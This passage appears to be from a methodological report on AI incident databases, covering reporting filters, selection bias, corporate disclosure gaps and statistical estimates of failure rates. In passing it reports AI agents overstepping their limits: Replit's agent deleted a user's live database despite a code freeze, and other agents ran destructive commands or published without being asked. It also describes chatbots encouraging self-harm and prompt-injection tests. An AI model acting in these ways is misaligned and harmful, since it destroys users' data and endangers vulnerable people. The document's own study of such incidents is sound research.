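4. Let editors reject a submission at once if its source does not exist or does not mention the event, as with speedy deletion.
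5. Give credit only for submissions that editors accept.

The last point matters because the AIID has a public leaderboard of submitters and recruits editors from among them. According to *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023), half of the active editors had earned their positions by submitting many high-quality incidents. This is a good way to find skilled editors, and a place on a leaderboard is a much weaker temptation than money. But if the ranking rewarded volume alone, anyone could reach the top by submitting reports written by a language model.

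Asking submitters whether they used AI would be less useful than any of these checks. Curl's experience suggests that dishonest submitters would soon learn to answer no. An honest submitter who used AI to translate a local court ruling into English might be put off by having to answer yes. The editor needs to know whether the ruling exists and what the court found, and can check both without knowing whether AI wrote the submission.

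## Which failures never reach the databases

Editors can check, merge, label and correct only the reports they receive. Many AI failures are never reported, and these tend to differ from the recorded ones in whom they harm, where those people live and how quickly the harm appears.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event has to pass before it appears in a public database:

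1. Detection. The harm occurs and somebody is able to notice it.
2. Attribution. Somebody recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
3. Recording. Somebody makes a record of the harm, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture. The database picks up the report.
6. Scope. The event fits the database's definition of an incident.

Two of their examples are at opposite ends of the range. In one, a US chatbot's shocking reply goes viral. In the other, a credit-scoring model in a country where English is not the main language penalises people in certain postcodes. The table shows what might happen to each.

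| Filter | Shocking chatbot reply | Biased credit scores |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The user sees the reply at once. | Each applicant sees only one rejection, and the pattern appears only across thousands. |
| Attribution | Everyone knows that a chatbot wrote it. | The bank's letter may not mention a model. |
| Recording | The user has the chat history. | The bank may overwrite the scores when it replaces the model. |
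| Disclosure | The user posts the reply, and the company makes a statement. | No applicant can afford to sue, and the bank has no reason to publish. |
| Capture | Volunteers read about it in the English-language press. | A local newspaper story, if there is one, may reach no volunteer. |
| Scope | Editors accept it if the consequences are serious enough. | Editors may class it as an issue if nobody can identify a specific event. |

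Other cases are stopped by only one or two of the filters. For example, evidence of algorithmic bias may come out years later in a lawsuit, and governments may suppress a terrorism-related incident for national security reasons.

### How the filters multiply

An event's chance of reaching the database is the product of its chances of passing each of the six filters, given that it has passed the earlier ones. In a hypothetical example, two harms are equally common, but one has a 90% chance of passing each filter and the other has a 50% chance. The database would receive 53% (0.9⁶) of the events of the first kind and 1.6% (0.5⁶) of the second, or about 34 records of the first harm for every record of the second.

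The filters can even make the rarer of two harms look more common. If the second harm had 10,000 events, ten times as many as the first, the database would have 156 records of it, and the first would still appear more than three times as common.

A database can only partly correct this because it directly controls only the last two filters. If its editors found every published report and accepted every event, the second harm's chance of reaching the database would rise from 1.6% to 0.5⁴, or 6.3%. The other 94% of such harms would still drop out before any editor could see them.

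Some real gaps between failures and recorded cases are far larger. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found six individual cases from that year in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The estimate is rough, and the figures measure slightly different things, since most of those conversations probably did not end in an injury. But the conversations are private, so usually only the user and the chatbot's developer could know about them.

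### What reliance on the news leaves out

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyses the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AIID as of March 2025 and warns that they do not represent AI harms worldwide. The press prefers surprising or controversial events and covers some groups of victims more than others. Harms that nobody has yet investigated or put into words are likely to be missing. Volunteers submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that appear in the media.

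A few editors submit much of the material, so their interests can also shape the collection. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, which uses AI to locate gunfire from sound recordings. ShotSpotter may fail unusually often, but Richards and colleagues note that a small team of editors submitted many of these reports.

The number of reports attached to an incident is a poor measure of how much attention it received. One prolific submitter said they stopped looking for more articles when new ones added nothing or when time ran out.

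Journalists' interests also change over time. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) used software to group the AIID's reports by topic. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robots then declined, while stories about predictive policing and other systems with wider social effects increased. Reports about generative AI surged after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of these shifts reflect changes in the technology, but the decline in robot stories does not show that robots became safer.

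The AIID also took in fewer reports in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a limitation in data collection rather than a real decline in incidents. Anyone who plotted the annual totals without knowing this could mistake 2022 for a safe year and 2023 for an unusually dangerous one.

Slow harms are hard to report because they often don't happen on a particular day. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists growing dependence on an AI system, subtle persuasion and lasting emotional problems as examples. According to the study, its data probably undercount all three. It also found no incident that included a child's own account. Every case came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, so a child's experience could enter the collection only if one of them decided it mattered.

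### Language and country

The AIID's reports come almost entirely from English-language media, according to Richards and colleagues. The OECD says the articles that Event Registry processes for the OECD's monitor, AIM, are also in English.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted incidents by country in AIAAIC, a human-curated collection of AI incidents and controversies. The United States accounted for 424, or 46.9%, although it has about 4% of the world's population. Some of this excess is probably real, because Americans were early and heavy users of AI. The rest arises because journalists and volunteers look more closely at the United States, and the count doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

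The same paper lists Tesla as the AIID's most frequent deployer, with 39 incidents, followed by Facebook with 36 and Google with 28. A car crash happens in public and usually leads to a police report, so it passes the first four filters easily. A faulty recommendation or a wrongly rejected job application may pass none of them.

AIID editors found incidents in Kosovo's local press, and similar searches in other countries would probably find more, but they require people who can read the local language.

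Research that compares countries can have the same gap. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news coverage of AI risks in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, but uses only articles in English. It therefore leaves out coverage in Hindi, Hebrew or Zulu, which may concern different people and AI systems.

### Harms at work, and records that nobody can find

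Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched AIM and the AIID for cases in which AI affected workers. AIM's "workers" label returned 600 US incidents from January 2023 to August 2024. Many concerned arts and entertainment, where Hollywood actors and writers had gone on strike partly over AI. Journalists covered the strikes heavily, and Ledford points out that such coverage has little to do with how many workers in an industry AI could harm.

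AIM had also marked 35% of the 600 incidents involving workers as future threats, which are warnings about what AI might do rather than accounts of what it had done. The share across all its incidents was 25%.

The AIID had no label for workers. Ledford downloaded its 721 incidents, searched the reports for seven terms such as "hiring" and "workplace", and read the matches. About 126 incidents matched, and 57 of them were about labour. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were about labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were, because that word also appears in stories about payments to consumers. The search could not show how many labour incidents contain none of the seven terms.

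For example, a helpline for people with eating disorders used a chatbot in place of human staff. One of the labels Ledford examined describes the task an AI system performs, so it can record that this system was a chatbot, but none can record the staff it replaced or the emotional side of their work.

The labels act as a seventh filter, this one between the database and its users. An official who searches for harm to workers and finds few records may conclude that such harm is rare, even if the database contains more records of it.

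### What companies tell their investors

Companies know about failures that no journalist has heard of, so their own publications could fill some of the gaps. Companies listed in the United States must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. These reports must include *material* risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

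Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how often known AI incidents appear in these filings. They began with the 1,389 AIID incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 and kept those involving a US-listed company that files domestic reports. They excluded 400 incidents because they could not identify the organisation with enough confidence, 398 because the record named no specific firm, 243 because the company was private, and 41 because it was foreign or no longer listed. That left 307 incidents and 21 companies. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

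| Strongest disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely related to the incident. It matched both the technology and the harm in just 84 of those 278 cases. The incidents that companies did disclose mostly had financial or legal consequences. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving subsidiary Cruise.

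To check whether their search had missed any disclosures, Chincholikar and Chawla read the full filings for 40 of the 300 undisclosed incidents and found none. This check is limited because half of the 40 came from the small group whose filings had nothing related. The other 20 came from the 278 incidents whose filings had general language, and finding no misses in those 20 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%, or 39 of the 278. Even at that rate, around 85% of the 307 incidents would have gone undisclosed.

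The result does not show that the companies broke the law. Most single incidents are probably too small to matter to an investor in Alphabet or Meta, which together account for 167 of the 307. The study covers only incidents that were already public. But if companies rarely mention even those, their filings are unlikely to reveal many failures that newspapers missed.

A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?*, supports the same conclusion. It used a more lenient test for 1,901 incidents, checking whether a company's filings named the right type of risk out of 24. About half of the incidents passed, but the companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 (1.7%).

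Filings named a matching risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of "social system harms", which include disinformation and damage to the information people rely on. In one such case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings named no matching risk before or after this happened.

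Harms spread across society are scarce in both news reports and securities filings, because journalists have trouble finding an individual victim to write about and companies rarely face a lawsuit or fine that would make the harm material. Securities filings also cannot cover three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents in *Whose Risks Count?*, which involve no company registered with the SEC.

### The Agent Incident Registry as a worked audit

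Kumar and colleagues describe how the Agent Incident Registry (AIR) was built in enough detail that readers can see where events dropped out and how this affects the results.

1. They searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, companies' disclosures, academic demonstrations, news articles and court records. This produced 602 candidates.
2. To admit a record, they had to open at least one supporting web page and copy a quotation from it that established the event or the flaw. They put 52 leads without such a page into quarantine and left them out of all the statistics.
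3. They looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, sources, quotations, dates and titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.
4. The curator assigned or settled the labels, marking a field as unknown if the source did not settle it.
5. A second person checked all 487 records and their labels.

The second reviewer could see the first person's labels. This is a reasonable way to catch omissions and obvious mistakes, but people tend to accept plausible existing labels. Kumar and colleagues therefore do not report a rate of agreement.

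Some of the 52 quarantined leads probably describe real failures whose evidence has disappeared from the web. Keeping the list is good practice because a later reviewer can return to a lead if a source turns up. Most databases do not show unconfirmed leads.

AIR also excludes a lot by design, including deepfakes, disputes over training data, audits of bias in a model's output, and conventional models that decide eligibility. The biased credit-scoring model falls into the last category, so AIR would exclude it even if everybody knew about it.

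Kumar and colleagues sorted the records by how each event became public, and separately recorded whether a real party had suffered a consequence.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Vulnerability reported by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 | 1% |
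| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

These differences mostly reflect how people find each kind of event. Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, a safety failure that became public because he lost data. If a safeguard had stopped the agent, he might have had nothing to post about. Victims are also often the first to notice real attacks. Security researchers, by contrast, look for flaws and report them so that the company can fix them before there are any victims.

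The 38% overall share of records with realized harm therefore depends on the mix of sources. If Kumar and colleagues had found another 199 vulnerability reports like the ones they have, the share would have fallen to 27% without any change in how agents behave.

Among records of generative AI systems that took the harmful or potentially harmful action themselves, the share involving realized harm is lower, at 24% (81 of 336). The websites that had supplied the most records were removed to see how much the share depends on a few publishers.

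| Records included | Total | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative agents that acted | 336 | 81 | 24% |
| Without the largest website | 261 | 81 | 31% |
| Without the ten largest websites | 166 | 67 | 40% |

The website that supplied the most records belongs to an independent security researcher, and none of its 75 records involves realized harm. The ten largest websites supplied 170 records, just over half the total, and 14 of these (8%) involve realized harm. When all ten are removed, the share rises to 40% because the remaining records include fewer demonstrations and more accidents and attacks.

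The 40% is no closer to the truth about deployed agents than the 24%, because both describe a collection that leaves out the many tasks in which nothing went wrong. The comparison does show that the usual 95% interval around the 24% (20–29%) greatly understates how much the figure could change. When Kumar and colleagues accounted for similarities among records from the same website, the interval widened to 15–38%.

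The mix of sources can also create a false pattern. Among the 336 records, realized harm occurs in 8% of those about assistants, which mostly respond to a user's requests, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This gap may largely reflect the types of record in each group, since 76 of the 83 assistant records are vulnerability reports or research demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents. If we count only attacks in the wild and safety failures, harm occurred in six of seven cases for assistants and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous agents. These shares are nearly the same, though seven cases are too few to settle the matter. Autonomy may well increase the danger, but we can't determine that from these records.

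AIR has even less information about whether safeguards work. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not establish whether a safeguard held or failed. Kumar and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest. Their employer sells security products for AI agents, so it has a stake in which risks attract attention.

### What an incomplete collection is good for

One well-documented case proves that a kind of harm can occur, even without a representative sample. After the Replit deletion, an engineer could no longer assume that telling an agent about a code freeze would protect a live database, regardless of how many similar deletions happened that year.

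The AI Incident Database was founded on the argument that companies need a shared record of past failures. That argument does not depend on a representative sample either, because a company that wants to avoid repeating a mistake needs a clear account of how it happened more than an estimate of how common it is.

Kumar and colleagues give the example of InjecAgent, a security test for AI agents. In each of its 1,054 cases, an attacker has hidden instructions in material that the agent reads. AIR includes 92 safety failures with no attacker, such as running destructive commands or publishing something without being asked. An agent could therefore pass every InjecAgent case and still delete a customer's database. A few genuine cases are enough to show that the test leaves something out, so AIR's selection bias does not weaken this point. The bias would matter if a developer used the number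 of records to decide how much testing each danger deserves, which Kumar and colleagues warn against.

Critics object that news articles rarely explain how a system failed, and Richards and colleagues largely agree. They cite a 2022 study by Macrae that identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death caused by an autonomous vehicle, but Macrae could use detailed reports from official investigators, which most incidents lack. Companies seldom supply the missing details. AIID editors had tagged 163 reports as responses to incidents, but only about five were official statements volunteered by a developer or deployer, and even these did not explain what would change.

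Richards and colleagues argue that the AIID is still valuable for studying how people and institutions react. In 2023, students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. The reports cover the parents' campaign, the school's response, a police investigation that recovered no images, and calls for new laws. Researchers can learn from these reports where the victims sought help and what help they received, even though nobody knows how many other schools had similar cases.

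A report also has to be true to serve as an existence proof. The AIID records allegations, so an entry like the one on KPMG's faulty citations cannot prove that an AI research tool caused the errors. One case with server logs and a confession is better evidence that a failure can happen than 50 unconfirmed cases.

The lack of records is much harder to interpret, but the six filters help. If each event has a 53% chance of reaching the database, as with the first invented harm, the chance that ten independent events all go unrecorded is about one in 2,000. If each has a 1.6% chance, the chance that all ten go unrecorded is 85%. Fatal crashes of self-driving cars are probably closer to the first case, because regulators investigate them and journalists report them. If a search for such deaths in a given city finds nothing, there were probably few or none. Finding no records of biased credit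 scores, however, is hardly evidence that they are rare.

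## Estimating how common failures are from incomplete reports

People often cite rising incident counts as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. The AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The annual figure stayed under 100 until 2022.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how often somebody reports the harm. As a formula:

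recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance of being recorded

The last factor is the chance that a harm passes all six filters and is recorded. The AIID's 55% rise could reflect very different changes in harm per unit of exposure, depending on how the other two factors changed.

| Exposure | Chance of being recorded | Harm per unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Up 55% |
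| Tripled | Unchanged | Down 48% |
| Tripled | Doubled | Down 74% |
| Tripled | Halved | Up 4% |

The chance that an incident is recorded has almost certainly changed. The AIID's Daniel Atherton attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny of AI (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Editors also keep adding older incidents, so the total for 2024 had a year longer to grow than the total for 2025. Comparing the totals the same length of time after each year ended would be fairer.

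A single total can also hide opposite trends. Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022. The total also doesn't reflect the size of each incident. By one estimate, the chatbot Grok at one point produced 6,700 sexualised images an hour. At that rate, it produced more images in four minutes than the AIID has incidents for all of 2025.

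Surveys don't depend on journalists. Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey asked organisations about their own AI incidents, and the share reporting any was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among these organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that problems grew mainly at organisations that already had some, though these organisations may have been using AI more.

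### Incidents as a share of AI news

Incident counts in the OECD's monitor, AIM, have also risen, peaking at 435 in January 2026. But in September 2026, the OECD wrote on the monitor's front page that incidents had "gone down as a share of all AI news", whereas a conference talk in January 2026 had described the share as stable (OECD, 2026). The two statements may differ because they cover different periods.

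The AIID's count has no denominator. AIM's denominator is the number of AI-related news events, about 1,000 a day according to the OECD's methodology. Dividing by it corrects for changes in how much the press covers AI. If newspapers hire more technology reporters and all AI coverage doubles, reported incidents double too, but their share of AI news events stays the same.

However, the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 daily AI news events are incidents one year, and 30 of 2,000 the next, because journalists have written more about investment and new products. Incidents have risen by half, but their share has fallen from 2% to 1.5%. That fall does not show whether a conversation or car journey has become safer.

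AIM also switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024. The OECD is using language models to relabel earlier stories, but until it finishes, a trend that spans the switch may partly reflect the change of method.

Shares are even harder to interpret for individual kinds of harm. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's stories into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some themes' shares of coverage grow, some shrink, and some rise and fall. Because the shares add up to 100%, one theme's share can fall just because coverage of another grew. If privacy stories rise from 20 out of 100 to 25 out of 200, their share falls from 20% to 12.5%.

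### Incidents per unit of use

A better denominator would measure use directly. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series: AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and by Anthropic, such as the number of accounts banned. Their usage index combines five series, including ChatGPT's weekly users, the amount of text models process, and companies' spending on access to AI models.

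With 2023 set to 1, the incident index reached 3.77 in 2025 and the usage index reached 19.26, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. When the researchers removed any one series, the fall was still between 69% and 89%.

The size of the fall depends heavily on which count of failures is used and what it is divided by. AIID incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91% in two years, or about 70% a year. The only measure from a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message, fell by 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. This may understate the improvement, because moderation actions also rise when a company gets better at detecting misuse.

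The ratio still depends on both how often harm occurs and how often it is reported. Trout and colleagues suspect that people increasingly leave AI failures unreported as AI becomes routine. If the chance of an incident being recorded halved over the two years, the real fall in incidents per unit of use would be about 60%, not 80%. Spending and processed text are also imperfect measures of exposure. A model that reasons at length may generate many times more text to answer the same question, but the user still gets only one answer that could be wrong.

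Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and call their conclusion "directional but not definitive". Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has a commercial interest in how insurable AI appears.

Failure rates are easier to estimate for driverless cars because US regulators require companies to report crashes that meet certain criteria. The count therefore depends much less on journalists. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reported crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5.

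The 2025 mileage is the weakest number here. The researchers scaled it up from figures published by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. A share of 68% would give about 7.5 crashes per million miles, and 49% would give about 4.4. Both are below the earlier rate of 9.4, so the rate appears to have fallen whichever estimate is right.

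### How birdwatchers record what they did not see

Without a record of uneventful use, researchers can arrive at absurd failure rates. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that lost $440 million in 45 minutes. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) calculates from this one event that each software installation had a 98% chance of failing. The calculation omits the many times Knight had presumably installed new software without a disaster.

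Citizen science projects have had to solve this problem because volunteers prefer to report interesting sightings. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology asks birdwatchers who use its eBird database to submit *complete checklists*, which include every species the observer could identify, the time spent and the distance covered. If a checklist from an hour along two kilometres of river does not include a kingfisher, researchers know that somebody looked and did not find one.

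Knowing how long people spent looking makes it possible to correct for effort. Suppose birdwatchers report 30 kingfishers in one town and 10 in another. If they spent 600 hours looking in the first town and 50 in the second, the rates are 5 and 20 per 100 hours. The second town probably has more kingfishers, or at least they are easier to find there.

An observer can also miss a bird that is present. *Occupancy models* estimate how often this happens from repeated visits to the same places. If a species is present and each visit has an independent chance p of detecting it, the chance of missing it on all k visits is

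(1 − p)ᵏ

With a 30% chance per visit, five visits would miss a species that is present 17% of the time.

Researchers can estimate p from the visits themselves. Suppose volunteers visit 100 ponds twice each. They hear a certain frog on both visits at 10 ponds, only on the first visit at 10, only on the second at 10, and never at 70. Of the 20 ponds where they heard it on the first visit, they heard it again at 10, so p is about 50%. Volunteers would then miss the frog on both visits at about 25% of the ponds where it lives. The 30 ponds where they heard it are the other 75%, so the frog probably lives at about 40.

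*Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) applied such a model to volunteers' records from 32 wetland sites in Maryland. The volunteers detected American toads at about 34% of the sites, but the model estimated that toads were present at 49%. For spring peepers, which are small frogs with a loud call, the figures were 83% and 85%. A simple count would have exaggerated the difference between the two species. The method assumes that the species does not arrive at or leave a site between visits and that nobody mistakes one species for another.

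Incident databases have no equivalent of a complete checklist. A recruited panel of users could provide one by recording every task they give an AI agent for a month, including the tasks that go well. If 500 users recorded 50,000 tasks and 25 ended with an unauthorised deletion, the rate would be one in 2,000. The 95% interval would run from about 17 to 37 deletions per 50,000 tasks, though it could be somewhat wider because one careless user may account for several deletions. AI companies could do the same on a far larger scale with a random sample of their logs.

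The AIID's editors could also keep a public log of their own searches, which would take much less work. They found at least 15 incidents when they searched Kosovo's local press. Listing the outlets, keywords, dates and number of incidents found for each search would show which other countries they had searched as thoroughly. The log should include searches that found nothing, so that readers can distinguish countries with few incidents from countries nobody had searched. If two editors searched the same newspapers independently, they could use the incidents that only one of them found to estimate how many both had missed.

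### Estimating a total from two overlapping databases

Capture-recapture works on a similar principle. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If a fifth of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about a fifth of the population. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the simplest version, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, and notes that researchers have used capture-recapture to estimate the number of software faults.

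Suppose one incident database has 400 incidents, another has 300, and 60 appear in both. The first database contains 60 of the second's 300 incidents, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, the total is

400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

The two databases together contain 640 different incidents, so about 1,360 would be missing from both.

The estimate is very sensitive to errors in matching. If reviewers fail to recognise 20 of the 60 shared incidents, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimated total rises from 2,000 to 3,000. False entries also inflate the estimate. If AI played no part in 40 of the first database's incidents, and none of these appear in the second, the correct estimate is 360 × 300 / 60, or 1,800.

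When both databases rely on the same newspapers, the effect is the opposite. The method assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second, but a story on the front page of a national newspaper will probably enter both. Suppose the true total is 5,500 incidents, of which 500 get wide coverage and 5,000 get almost none.

| | Real total | In database A | In database B | In both |
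|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely covered | 500 | 300 | 225 | 135 |
| Barely covered | 5,000 | 100 | 75 | 1.5 |
| All | 5,500 | 400 | 300 | 136.5 |

The formula gives a total of about 880, less than a sixth of the real figure, even though the databases are independent within each row. Estimating the two rows separately would give the right answer on average, but in practice the estimate for the second row would depend on whether reviewers happened to find one, two or no shared incidents.

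Researchers in other fields have developed more elaborate versions. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems, divides incidents into groups, and estimates the numbers of unreported incidents and deaths. This approach would be useful for AI too, because unreported incidents are probably less severe on average than reported ones. Other models use three or more lists to allow for some dependence between them.

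No statistical model can correct a capture-recapture estimate if one list was copied from another. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accidents, dropped a planned capture-recapture estimate because the corpus already included the two comparison lists. The Agent Incident Registry has a similar problem because it used other incident databases as sources.

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of AI incidents. The closest work is *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), which sets out six conditions for using the method on incomplete logs of AI agents' actions but uses only synthetic data. *Whose Risks Count?* has already matched records across the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, so its data would be a good starting point. If the matching was accurate, the resulting estimate would probably be too low, because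 the three databases draw on many of the same newspapers.

### How often chatbots respond badly to people at risk

Mengesha and colleagues instead estimated harm and exposure separately for one narrowly defined problem. They began with a *monitoring question*, which specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period.

One of their questions is how many times a year a chatbot responds to US users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm by encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them. They count each such response as a harm, whether or not the user is injured.

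Nobody publishes this number, so the researchers combined several partial sources:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, of whom roughly 18% were in the United States.
2. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services fell from about 75% to 60%. Scaling up for the other services gives 34 million weekly US chatbot users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
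3. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to everyone, this gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. From OpenAI's tests of its models, the researchers estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

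The result is 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm rose by two-thirds, but exposure tripled, so the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. The second rate is 0.56 times the first. (The paper prints this step as "3/1.7 = 0.55", with the division upside down.)

The annual totals do not show how sharply harm changed during 2025. A rough monthly reconstruction from the same inputs gives about 640,000 harmful conversations in July and 130,000 in December. If the inputs are right, harm was rising quickly until OpenAI changed its default model in August and was well below its 2024 level by the end of the year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period.

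Some of the assumptions affect the rates less than they seem to. If the true share of users at risk were 0.05% instead of 0.15%, both the harmful conversations and the total would be a third as large, so the rates would still be 60% and 33%.

Applying OpenAI's figures to every chatbot is more doubtful, because Google had not published comparable data for Gemini, the second-largest service. If ChatGPT handled 60% of the 12 million conversations in 2025 and improved as OpenAI reported, while every other chatbot stayed at 60% undesirable responses, there would have been about 5.3 million harmful conversations, and the overall rate would have fallen to 44% instead of 33%. For the overall rate not to have fallen, the other chatbots would have had to respond badly in every conversation. The missing data therefore cast doubt on how far the rate fell, but not on whether it fell.

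The figure for 2024 is less reliable because OpenAI published no results for models older than GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. The 60% for the first months of that year is therefore a guess. If only a third of responses in 2024 were undesirable, the rate did not fall between the two years.

OpenAI also judged its own models, using conversations it had chosen for being "challenging". Ordinary conversations are probably easier, so the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are likely too high. The tests may also miss the most dangerous cases. Models tend to respond worse as conversations get longer, and several of the people whose deaths led to news coverage had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Many were teenagers, who are heavy users of companion apps such as Character.AI, and those apps may behave quite differently from ChatGPT.

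### What the 58.6% means

The researchers sort each question into one of four categories. A problem is *Escalating* if exposure and harm per unit of exposure are both rising, and *Mitigating* if exposure is rising but harm per unit is falling. It is *Concentrating* if exposure is falling but harm per unit is rising, and *Receding* if both are falling. The chatbot question falls under *Mitigating*, which may mislead readers because the total number of harmful conversations still rose by 1.6 million.

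The researchers attach an uncertainty factor to each estimate. The factor is 1.5 for the exposure estimates and 2 for the harm estimates, so the true number of harms for 2024 has a 95% chance of being between 1.2 and 4.8 million. A computer then draws many random values from these ranges and classifies each draw. The final weights are 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating.

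Under the published formulas, the rate fell in about 82% of draws, not 58.6%. It rose in about 14% and barely changed in the rest. The method then rescales the weights of the four categories so that they add up to about 68%, the difference between the 82% and the 14%, and assigns the remainder to Unclassifiable. This rule is deliberately cautious, but a reader who takes 58.6% as the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation will underestimate the probability the model implies.

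The draws also treat harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. Overestimating the number of users would therefore inflate both, and the error would cancel out of the rate. Accounting for this would make the fall look more certain, but the factors of 2 and 1.5 are rough judgments and may be too small for 2024, for which much of the data is missing.

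### Setting limits on what is missing

A researcher who does not want to guess about unreported cases can calculate bounds on how much those cases could change the estimate. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind, and Srivastava and Sah suggest using them with incident databases.

Suppose 1,000 companies use coding agents, and 600 answer a survey about whether an agent has deleted data they needed. Thirty say yes. If none of the other 400 had such a loss, 3% of all the companies did, and if all 400 did, the share is 43%. Assuming the answers are accurate, the true share must lie between these figures, whatever the reasons for not replying. Of the companies that replied, 5% had lost data. If we also assume that the rate among the others was at most three times as high, or 15%, the upper limit falls to 9%.

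An incident database has no list of 1,000 companies, so it puts no upper limit on the number of incidents. A researcher can instead assume limits on the chance that an incident is recorded. If between 1% and 10% of incidents reach the AIID, its 233 incidents in 2024 represent between 2,330 and 23,300 real ones, and its 362 in 2025 represent between 3,620 and 36,200. These ranges overlap so much that the real number could have risen or fallen. The 55% rise in the count reflects a real rise only if the chance of being recorded grew by less than 55%. The Observatory's rising count of posts about misbehaving agents is ambiguous in the same way.

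The database's correct records set a lower limit for the estimate. Mengesha and colleagues apply it by discarding any simulated value below the recorded count. This limit makes almost no difference for chatbots and self-harm, where the AIID has a handful of individual cases and the estimate is in the millions, but it could matter for driverless car crashes.

For some harms, even a rough estimate would be misleading. In 2025, about 4,400 investment fraud complaints to the FBI mentioned AI, while about 62,000 complaints concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to an official body or a consumer organisation, which would imply roughly 1.24 million victims of that type of scam. The highest of these numbers is about 280 times the lowest.

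Mengesha and colleagues use direct measurements if possible, otherwise combinations of partial sources, and experts' estimates as a last resort. They give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. They also don't infer a trend from a database with fewer than three full matches in either period. By that rule, the AIID's records could not support a trend for chatbots and self-harm, because the search found only two matches for 2024. The paper nevertheless cites the rise in those records as consistent with its main estimate.

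| Question | Harm in each period | Exposure in each period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
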